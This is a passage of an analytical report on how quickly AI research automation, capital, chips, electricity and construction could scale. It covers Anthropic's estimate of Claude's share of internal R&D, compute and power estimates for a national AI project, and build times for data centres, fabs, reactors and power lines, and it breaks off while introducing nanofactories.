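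The index measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old pace, research would have been at most 1.35 times faster. The rest of the work probably got faster too, since Claude took part in most of it. Even so, the index can jump by a large amount without research doubling in speed.

The method's obvious weakness is that Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's own contribution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated how automated it was. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access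 comparable to that of its staff. This could make such figures easier to check.

Surveys of staff also have problems. The developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, the research organisation METR cited its own findings on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. But it also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

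### Whether AI research can feed on itself

A company whose research is less than twice as fast today could still speed up quickly if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, worked out how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

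- the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
- the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the increase in AI capability that comes from better algorithms

If the product is above one, progress accelerates by itself. If it is below one, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless more people or computing power are added.

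Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. Because ideas get harder to find, the next doubling needs twice as much research effort to arrive equally fast. To keep that pace, each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, based on the gains reported for AI engineers. A doubling in efficiency therefore raises productivity by only about 50%, and the product of the three quantities is about 0.6.

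This estimate depends partly on self-reported gains, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that the inputs are uncertain. They also think the feedback has been getting stronger, so 9% may already be out of date. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort yields less than they calculated.

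A product below one would count against MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, which needs this feedback. They gave it roughly even odds in 2025. Their conservative scenario doesn't need the feedback, because algorithms continue to improve and people keep adding computing power to run the models.

Even strong feedback might last only a while. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the total computing power needed can't fall by more than half, for the same reason as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

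They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. AI may advance fastest on problems where a computer can check the answer within minutes, as it often can when the goal is to make a program run faster. A model could become excellent at such problems while getting only slightly better at planning a chemistry experiment whose result takes a month to arrive.

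## How much capital, computing power and electricity one project could gather

AI research labour runs on chips, so a project that uses a lot of it needs capital to buy the chips and electricity to power them. In 2026 four technology companies are spending nearly six times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak, and nearly three times NASA's peak share under Apollo. But no single project controls that money, and some of it probably only raises the price of scarce equipment.

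### Capital as a share of GDP

British railway companies invested £44 million in 1847, according to Property Chronicle. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) puts the size of the economy at £460–600 million a year, so this investment was between 7% and 10% of GDP. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* gives 7%, which was half of all investment in the country. At the peak, about twice as many people were building railways as were serving in the British Army. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new line, but companies had built only about 4,000 by the early 1850s. Shareholders lost heavily because costs were higher and demand was lower than expected.

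The investor Tunguz cites a peak of 6% of GDP in 1870 for investment in American railroads. A figure of 20% also circulates online. A forum user, tripletao, looked for its source and found only a working paper that puts railroad investment at about 3% of GDP in the 1850s. The 20% figure may come from adding up several years of investment.

Only war has taken a much larger share of GDP. By Tunguz's figures, the United States spent $63 billion on defence in 1944 out of a GDP of $175 billion, or 36% (Tunguz gives 37.8%). That money paid for soldiers, food and ordinary weapons as well as the bomb. The Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of GDP, about a hundredth of what the government spent on defence at the height of the war.

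*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) estimates that the largest data-centre companies' capital spending rose from 0.3% of American GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. That is nearly three times what the four spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). An estimate in Fortune (2026) puts $646 billion at about 2% of American GDP, so the October plans are about 2.3%.

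| Spending | Year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 7–10% |
| American railroads | 1870 | 6% |
| American defence | 1944 | 36% |
| American telecoms | 2000 | 1.2% |
| American housing | 2005 | 6.6% |
| Largest data-centre companies | 2025 | 1.4% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (planned) | 2026 | 2.3% |
| Largest data-centre companies (forecast) | 2027–29 | About 3% a year |

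The telecoms, housing and forecast figures are also Slok's. The comparison is rough because each figure depends on what the analyst counts. Slok's 1.2% covers only telecoms, while the historian Liaquat Ahamed, in Fortune (2026), counts all investment in information technology, which rose from 3% of GDP to nearly 5% between 1995 and 2000. The companies' totals for 2026 include spending outside the United States and on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such totals as one of the main proxies for AI investment, but warns that it is hard to tell how much of the spending is for AI.

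### Why several firms' spending is not one project

The four companies compete, so each builds its own data centres, and those that develop leading models pay separately for experiments and training. They also use many of their chips for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. It estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million. The five developers of leading models with the most capacity together probably had less than half of the world's total. The rest was used for other companies' models, social media recommendation systems and many other purposes.

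Competition can also push total investment too high. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms racing for a few dominant positions. Each firm invests partly to win revenue that would otherwise go to a rival, which benefits the firm but adds nothing to the economy. In the paper's cautious baseline, the firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, so a third of the spending is excess. A single owner could avoid this excess, but would lose some of the independent approaches that help when nobody knows the best route.

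A single project could therefore gain a lot from existing chips before it bought any new ones. Berg and Ho calculated in 2025 that pooling American computing resources would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much capacity, bringing the growth of training runs forward by about a year. Similarly, half of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would be nearly five times what OpenAI had.

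### When more money raises prices

Chip factories take years to build, so in the short run buyers compete for a nearly fixed supply. Suppose they double their spending on chips in a year when manufacturers can deliver only 25% more. The average price then rises by 60%, since 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6. At the old price, the extra chips would have cost a quarter of the added spending, so the other three-quarters goes to higher prices.

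Something like this seems to be happening. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Its *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) adds that data-centre construction has grown more slowly in real terms than in dollars, because building costs have risen. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Skilled workers are also scarce. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) reports that Morten Wierod, who runs the electrical equipment maker ABB, told Reuters there were not enough people and resources to build everything planned.

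Higher prices also attract new supply, so the limit loosens over several years. A sponsor who commits early to buying chips and transformers may persuade manufacturers to expand, while one who spends the same money later mostly takes equipment from other buyers. That may suit a sponsor who cares only about the project's speed, but it adds little to total output.

### Epoch AI's calculation for a national project

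In July 2025 Berg and Ho asked how large a training run (the computation that creates a model) the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if it treated AI like the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They assumed the government would start the project, pool private chips and find the political support.

They began with money. The peak shares of GDP for the Manhattan Project and for NASA under Apollo, 0.4% and 0.8%, would be $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy. They took the higher figure for three years and assumed that 80% of it would go on hardware. An H100 provides about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. The total speed of the chips is then

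0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second

This is roughly 17 million H100-equivalents. A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. Berg and Ho assumed that it would achieve 40% of the chips' peak speed, and that using less precise numbers would double that speed:

1.7 × 10^22 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

At $122 billion a year the answer would be half as large.

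Their second estimate started from Nvidia's sales. They projected its revenue forward, took the American share and allowed for older chips losing value. This gave the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips, which they said could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. With the speed assumptions from their first estimate, the result is closer to 1.9 × 10^29. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times the amount used for the largest model known when they wrote.

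Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. They focused on the hardest case, with all the chips at one site, because a run spread over several sites could draw on several local grids. They thought power would not be the main obstacle. Developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority for equipment or to requisition power from nearby plants.

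Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million H100s would draw about 38 GW, including a 10% allowance for cooling and other overheads. Berg and Ho lowered this figure by assuming that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. They also appear to have multiplied it by the 40% utilisation rate, but a chip running at 40% of its peak speed can still draw most of its full power. Without the utilisation factor, the project would need about 18 GW.

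Berg and Ho gave several reasons why their estimate might be too optimistic. Developers usually test a larger design on intermediate runs before they commit to it, and some of these runs have to be done one after another. If each run used about ten times as much computation as the last, a 500-fold increase would take three runs, which at 100 days each is most of a year, even with no time to analyse the results. Their calculation also leaves out the possibility that a national project's demand could raise chip prices. The government might start such a project only because of a war, perhaps over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips.

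### The calculation against late 2026

Companies are already spending money on this scale without a national project. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, close to the top of Berg and Ho's range, and the four companies together are spending three to six times as much as Berg and Ho's project would. But nobody has put anywhere near 27 million chips in one place.

| | National project, end of 2027 | Late 2026 |
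|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $122–244 billion | $720–740 billion, by four companies |
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 27 million | About 1.1 million at the largest site |
| Power | 7.4 GW (more likely about 18 GW) | About 1 GW at the largest site |
| Largest training run | 2 × 10^29 operations | No reliable public figure |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, run by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene is third at 824. Colossus 2 has more computing capacity than New Carlisle because its chips do more work per watt.

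These sites support the higher power estimate. In a June dataset, Epoch AI expected Abilene to have about 1 million H100-equivalents by November, which works out at roughly 0.8 kilowatts each. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 GW, or about 16 GW if newer chips were 40% more efficient. Cost also supports the higher estimate. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch AI's database, gives $35 billion for 1.1 GW at New Carlisle. At that price, 22 GW would cost $700 billion, close to three years at $244 billion a year, whereas 7.4 GW would cost only $235 billion.

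In the same dataset, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Growing from 1.1 million H100-equivalents to the 27 million the national project would need takes 4.6 doublings, so if the trend held, one site would reach that size in early 2029. The actual plans are slower. The largest site in the dataset, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about a seventh of the number needed.

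Data on training runs are poor, because companies have published little about their leading models since early 2025. Epoch AI earlier found that the computation used in training was growing four to five times a year. Berg and Ho put the largest model of early 2025 at 4 × 10^26 operations. If the trend continued from there, the largest run would reach between 2 × 10^28 and 4 × 10^28 operations by the end of 2027, a tenth to a fifth of the national project's run. Pooling the chips of several companies could close much of the gap, but the project would still need enough electricity and time for test runs.

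### From chips to AI research labour

A project can use its chips to run copies of a finished model as well as to train a new one. The labour they supply is

AI research labour = (chips ÷ chips per running copy) × working speed

Working speed is how much work a copy does in a day compared with one full-time person. A copy that thinks at a human pace but never stops works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so its working speed is 3.

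In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers, although they refer to tens of millions in their summary. They compared the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI's models could process in a day with the number that a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. Fighter's World sets out the inputs in *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?*. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 480,000 of them to run models.

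Running seven million workers on 480,000 chips takes about 0.07 chips per worker, so a copy with a working speed of 3 would need about 0.2 chips. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, as its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If capacity averaged about 1 million, each chip cost about $16,000 a year. A running copy would then have cost about $3,200 a year, and the equivalent of one full-time person about $1,100.

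Suppose the national project used 40% of its 27 million chips, or 10.8 million, to run copies at this rate:

(10.8 million ÷ 0.2) × 3 ≈ 160 million full-time workers

This number depends heavily on the cost per copy. If a person's work cost $15,000 instead of $1,100, the same chips would supply only about 12 million workers, though $15,000 is still a tenth of the pay of an engineer on $150,000. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that existing chips could replace only about 1% of the world's knowledge workers, even if AI could do every office task. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a more recent estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of leading models at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models.

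The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to the same Epoch AI page. A project could use the savings to run far more copies of an old model, or to run a better model that needs as many chips as the old one did.

Even a million more digital workers won't shorten a project's critical path if it depends on a task they can't do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the number of digital workers separately from the share of tasks that AI can perform. Denain and his colleagues likewise limited their estimate to the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do.

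Running copies also takes chips away from experiments and training. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models guessed that ten times the computing power would make the programme perhaps five times faster. That implies an exponent of about 0.7, close to the 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for extra researchers. It is one person's guess, but it suggests that computing power has diminishing returns too.

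### Who could concentrate the resources

Google comes closest to having enough chips of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. But about half of Google's machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business. If Google moved all its chips to one research project, it would lose the cloud customers who help pay for them.

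Companies also depend on investors. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) found that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. This was the first time that had happened in records going back to 2011. The companies can borrow or sell shares to cover the difference, but investors may object. After the third-quarter results, the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The same article reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027. If SpaceX can raise the money, it alone would exceed the top of Berg and Ho's range.

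The size of the economy would eventually limit even a company with willing investors. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have taken up most of the world's chips, they would have to more than double their spending every year to keep quadrupling their computing power annually. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $4 trillion in 2029, about an eighth of today's American GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

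An alliance of companies could pool chips without building new ones. Anthropic has agreed to rent computing power from its competitor xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A contract like this moves capacity from one developer to another, but the members of a joint project would also have to agree on a design, share their secrets and let one person decide who gets the chips. Governments might object to competitors cooperating so closely.

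The American government could override some of these objections. It can tax and borrow on a scale that no company can match, and it has legal powers to make suppliers fill its orders first. But private companies own most of the data centres and employ most of the engineers who know how to train large models, so the government would need their cooperation even if it took over their equipment. It would also depend on chip factories in Taiwan.

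China's government may find it easier to direct companies towards one project, but it has fewer advanced chips to give them. The only Chinese site in Epoch AI's June dataset, Alibaba's Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, when the largest American site had about 470,000. American rules prevent Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, though LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that they can still use them remotely. A government could hardly rely on remote access for a crash programme, because the chips' owners could cut it off at any time.

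## How fast factories, power plants and data centres can be built

A sponsor that has bought its chips or machines still needs a building and electricity. In 2024, crews took about four months to turn an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips. Recent nuclear reactors have taken between five and eleven years to build, and developers spent 17 years planning one American power line before construction began.

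### The stages of construction

Most projects need permits, site work, a building, equipment, installation and testing. Developers can order equipment while they wait for permits and while crews put up the building. Most installation has to wait for both the building and the equipment, and final tests have to wait for installation.

Suppose a data centre needs 6 months for permits, 12 for site work, 5 for installation and 2 for testing, and its transformers take 30 months to arrive. Two chains of steps lead to the opening:

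permits and building: 6 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 25 months

transformers: 30 + 5 + 2 = 37 months

The transformers are on the critical path, so the data centre opens after 37 months, and abolishing the permits would not make it open sooner. If the developer ordered the transformers a year before applying for permits, the data centre could open after 25 months. Faster permits would then help only if the transformers also arrived sooner.

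Ordering transformers before getting a permit is a form of concurrency. If the authorities refuse the permit, the developer is left with transformers for a site it can't use. In a shortage, it can probably sell them to another developer at little loss.

### Fast and typical cases

Builders use different start and end points when they measure construction time. Epoch AI, which tracks data centres with satellite images and permits, warns that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when its computers come online. The table therefore lists what each construction time covers.

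| Project | Dates | Time | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's first Colossus cluster, Memphis | 2024 | 122 days | Unspecified start | 100,000 chips online |
| A quick data centre of similar size | No single date | 16 months | Start of construction | Completion |
| OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, Texas | From 2024 | About 2 years (planned) | Start of construction | 1.2 GW |
| Tesla's Shanghai factory | 2019 | 8–10 months | Groundbreaking | Trial production |
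| Chip factories in Taiwan, average | 2010–2020 | 21 months | Start of construction | Production |
| Chip factories in the US, average | 2010–2020 | 30 months | Start of construction | Production |
| Three gas plants in Egypt, 14.4 GW | June 2015 – July 2018 | 3.1 years | Contract | Full operation |
| Fuqing 5 reactor, China | May 2015 – January 2021 | 5.7 years | First concrete | Commercial operation |
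| Barakah 1 reactor, Emirates | July 2012 – April 2021 | 8.7 years | First concrete | Commercial operation |
| Vogtle 3 reactor, US | March 2013 – July 2023 | 10.4 years | First concrete | Commercial operation |
| Changji–Guquan power line, China, 3,300 km | January 2016 – September 2019 | 3.7 years | Start of construction | Operation |
| SunZia power line, US, 890 km | September 2023 – 2026 (planned) | About 3 years, after 17 of planning | Start of construction | Operation |

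The figure of 16 months comes from Berg and Ho, who say people in the industry typically consider it very impressive. Larger sites take longer. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW at the biggest American sites ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though several of the end dates were forecasts.

Tesla's Shanghai factory took 8 months from groundbreaking to trial production, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), while Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives 10 months until it was ready for production. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 if demand is massive and cost is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. An American car plant can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months,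 so converting a suitable existing building can be nearly as fast as building a new factory in China.

Berg and Ho cite an earlier finding that power plants above 3 GW take about five years. They point to Egypt, where Siemens and its partners built three 4.8 GW gas plants at the same time, as proof that a determined government can do better.

### Why countries differ

Exyte, a company that designs and builds chip factories, has broken its typical schedules into parts, which Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reproduces:

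| Region | Permits and design (months) | Construction starts (month) | Construction (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

In every region, crews start building before the last permits and drawings are ready. An American factory takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one, with 8 of the extra months before construction starts and 11 during it. Exyte attributes the difference partly to permits and partly to Taiwanese crews working around the clock. Taiwanese builders also need less detailed blueprints because they know the work so well.

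VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, studied 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. They took 736 days on average in the Americas and 654 in Taiwan. Southeast Asia was the slowest region at 781 days, although Exyte puts Singapore and Malaysia close behind Taiwan in speed. American factories took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new ones fell from 55 to 22. China built 95 factories in the 2010s and got faster. VerWey partly blames American permitting, but he measures from the start of construction, so approvals obtained beforehand can't explain the trend. Lost practice and permits needed during construction could each explain some of it.

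TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has struggled with permits and a shortage of skilled workers in Arizona. Reuters' *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025) reports that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said every step there needed a permit and the factory took at least twice as long as one in Taiwan. Some of the rules did not exist locally, so TSMC had to help write them. Hot Air's *It's Still Hard to Build Things in the US* (2025) quotes Wei as putting the total at 18,000 rules and the cost at $35 million. Fortune (2023) reported that TSMC was bringing in specialists from Taiwan, although 12,000 people were already on the site every day.

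TSMC's first Arizona factory took about 3.7 years from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* gives nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, but seems to count from the announcement in May 2020. TSMC plans to build later factories in about two years, now that it has found reliable contractors and knows the obstacles.

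Practice matters for reactors too. Fuqing 5 was the first reactor of its design, but China had been building reactors almost continuously and four already stood on the site. When work on Vogtle 3 started, American companies had hardly begun a reactor since the 1970s, and the project's main supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt halfway through.

Power lines show the largest effect of politics. SunZia's crews expected to build 890 kilometres of line in about three years, close to the time China took for a line almost four times as long. The project spent the other 17 years choosing a route across New Mexico and Arizona, getting federal, state and local approval for it, and arranging customers and finance.

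### What the fast projects had in common

xAI did not construct a building for Colossus. It took over a vacant Electrolux factory, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes, and doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips in roughly another 92 days. The company could also start with chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*. City officials agreed to the project with a haste that alarmed some residents. Once the first rack of chips arrived, training began 19 days later, NVIDIA reports.

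Tesla had an empty site in Shanghai but plenty of official help. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai* credits the support of national ministries. Tesla already made the Model 3 in California, so it was setting up a second production line for a car it had already designed. Tesla reported that the Shanghai line cost about 65% less per unit of capacity than the American one. It later built a battery factory nearby, which made its first product nine months after construction began, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. The car factory was finished at much the same speed, which suggests that its speed wasn't just luck.

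A transformative project would have only some of these advantages. Its data centres could use standard chips and old industrial buildings, but the first nanofactory or fully automated mine would have no finished product to copy. Its builders would probably have to design some of the equipment themselves.

### What was still missing when the builders finished

The figure of 122 days is Elon Musk's. He announced on 2 September 2024 that the cluster had come online that weekend, so the count would have started in early May, about a month before the public heard of the project. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, says that local officials had already negotiated with xAI in private for months. (The centre's lawyers are suing xAI, but the dates are mostly a matter of public record.)

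Colossus also opened without enough grid power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*, it ran on portable gas turbines until a 150-megawatt substation connected it to the grid in 2025, and a second substation was still to come. Early reports described 14 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, or 35 megawatts in total, less than a quarter of what officials expected the site to draw. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines.

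xAI applied for a permit for its turbines about six months after it began running them, E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* reports. The county approved 15 in July 2025, having treated the others as temporary machines under an exemption of 364 days, as the Tri-State Defender explains. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines need permits.

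By then xAI had done much the same for Colossus 2. According to SemiAnalysis, it built in six months what had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. It put the turbines on the site of a former power plant just across the state line in Mississippi. The state approved 41 of them in March 2026, eight weeks after the application. Opponents sued in April and asked the court in May to shut the turbines down. The first Colossus took four months, but it would have taken a year or more if that time had included getting a grid connection and an air permit.

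Tesla's Shanghai factory had begun trial production by October 2019 but still lacked a manufacturing licence. It delivered its first 15 cars, all to employees, on 30 December, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019). That was about 17 months after Tesla signed the agreement in July 2018, and production still had to grow to the planned 150,000 cars a year.

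A reactor can take years to start operating after construction ends. The builders of Barakah 1 celebrated the end of construction in March 2018, but the operator's staff were not ready, and the regulator did not license the reactor until February 2020. TSMC's Arizona factory made good chips from its first trial runs, but in 2025 the company still had to ship the most advanced ones to Taiwan for packaging.

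### Shortages of equipment, grid connections and workers

In late 2025 GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, expected to end the year with about 80 GW of orders and reservations, stretching into 2029. That is four years of output at the rate of about 20 GW a year it planned to reach from mid-2026. A developer who orders a large turbine now may therefore wait longer for it than the Egyptian plants took to go from contract to full operation.

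Transformers are also scarce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid. These waits, of two and a half to nearly three years, are longer than most data centres take to build.

Grid operators must also study each new connection, because a large plant or customer can overload lines far away. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from connection request to operation, up from less than two years in 2008. Large customers now face queues too. By the end of 2025, companies had asked the main Texas grid operator to connect more than 200 GW of new demand, mostly data centres, though the most it had ever served was about 85 GW. Many requests are speculative, since a developer may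 apply in several places and build in one, but the operator can't easily tell which are serious.

Delays in connecting to the grid have pushed developers to generate their own power. Stargate Abilene was to start on gas turbines at the site and connect to the grid as the data centre grew, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Developers who do this have to wait for turbines instead of a grid connection, though smaller turbines and engines have usually been quicker to get than the largest models.

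Skilled labour limits how many of these projects can go ahead at once. The Abilene site had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Exyte estimates that a chip factory takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build. Even 12,000 people working 40 hours a week would need about 17 months to complete 35 million hours. Fortune (2025) reports that Wei told President Trump it would be "very, very difficult" to finish TSMC's American expansion in five years because of a shortage of skilled workers.

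### What AI, money and legal power could change

AI planning would help most before construction starts. It could draft permit applications, check designs for clashes and help officials review what developers submit. Exyte recommends testing a digital model of the whole factory before building it, which AI might do well. If AI and cooperative officials cut the American wait for permits and design from 14 months to 2, a chip factory would take 26 months instead of 38. Construction would take up the other 24 months. Better scheduling might shorten it somewhat, but it would still need welders and electricians.

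AI could also help grid operators study connection requests faster, but this wouldn't add capacity to the grid. A customer who needs a new transformer would still have to wait for one.

Companies can pay to move near the front of a queue. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, claims that xAI paid $24 million each for two substations, and that this cut a 12-to-18-month job to 97 days. The claim needs confirmation, but companies do have a financial reason to pay for speed. OpenAI's computing in 2025 cost roughly $16,000 a year per chip. At that rate, 100,000 idle chips waste $1.6 billion a year, so a $24 million substation pays for itself if it brings the opening forward by six days.

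A developer can buy another company's turbine reservation, but then that company waits instead. Manufacturers have been cautious about building new turbine and transformer factories because earlier booms ended with idle factories. A sponsor might have to guarantee orders for many years to get new ones built.

Some developers could avoid the grid queue by being flexible about when they use power. Epoch AI describes an arrangement in which a data centre sharply reduces its demand for 1% to 5% of the time, when the grid is under most strain, in exchange for power it couldn't otherwise have. Even at 5%, the data centre would lose about 18 days of full operation a year. That is better than waiting two years for a connection, and it does little harm to training runs, which can pause.

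Legal power would make the greatest difference to power lines, because approving them takes far longer than building them. If the government had been able to approve SunZia's route in one year, the line would have been finished in about four, provided customers and finance were ready. The gain would be smaller for chip factories. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a finding that permits for larger American projects can take 12 to 18 months. Even with faster approval, reactors would take more than five years to build at the Chinese pace, so a crash programme with a five-year deadline would have to finish reactors already under construction or reopen closed ones.

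The American government could also use the Defense Production Act to move a project's turbines ahead of other orders, as Berg and Ho suggested. Like the Manhattan Project's AAA certificates, such priority works best when it covers a small share of purchases. If every data centre, power plant and chip factory had priority, projects would again have to wait for one another.

With all these powers, one well-supported data centre could probably open within a year, using gas turbines taken from other buyers. A large gas plant or an American chip factory might take roughly two to three years. A sponsor who wants a thousand times more capacity also has to decide how much to build at once. Epoch AI points out that investors can increase computing power tenfold at a time and decide after each step whether to continue. If each step takes two years to build, three steps take six years. Building everything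 at once would take two years if equipment and workers were available, but the sponsor would have to pay for all of it before learning whether the first step was worth the money.

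## The technical steps to atomically precise manufacturing

Nobody has a complete design for a nanofactory, whereas engineers already know how to build data centres and power stations, even though construction takes years. The experiments that come closest to a nanofactory place a few atoms at a time. The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea of nanofactories to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out much of the physics in a textbook, *Nanosystems* (1992).

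### What a nanofactory would do

A nanofactory would turn simple chemicals into finished products, and it might fit on a desk. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a network of researchers who hope to build one, expects it to need natural gas, propane or acetylene, traces of other elements, electricity and cooling. A data file would define the product, as with a 3D printer.

Inside, tiny conveyors would carry reactive molecules to devices that press them onto a growing part. Larger devices would join these parts into bigger ones. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler describes a conveyor that moves at 10 centimetres per second, with molecules one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart. It would deliver

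0.1 m/s ÷ 10^−9 m = 10^8 molecules per second

*Nanosystems* more cautiously claims that each device could perform over a million operations per second. It also claims that a nanofactory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

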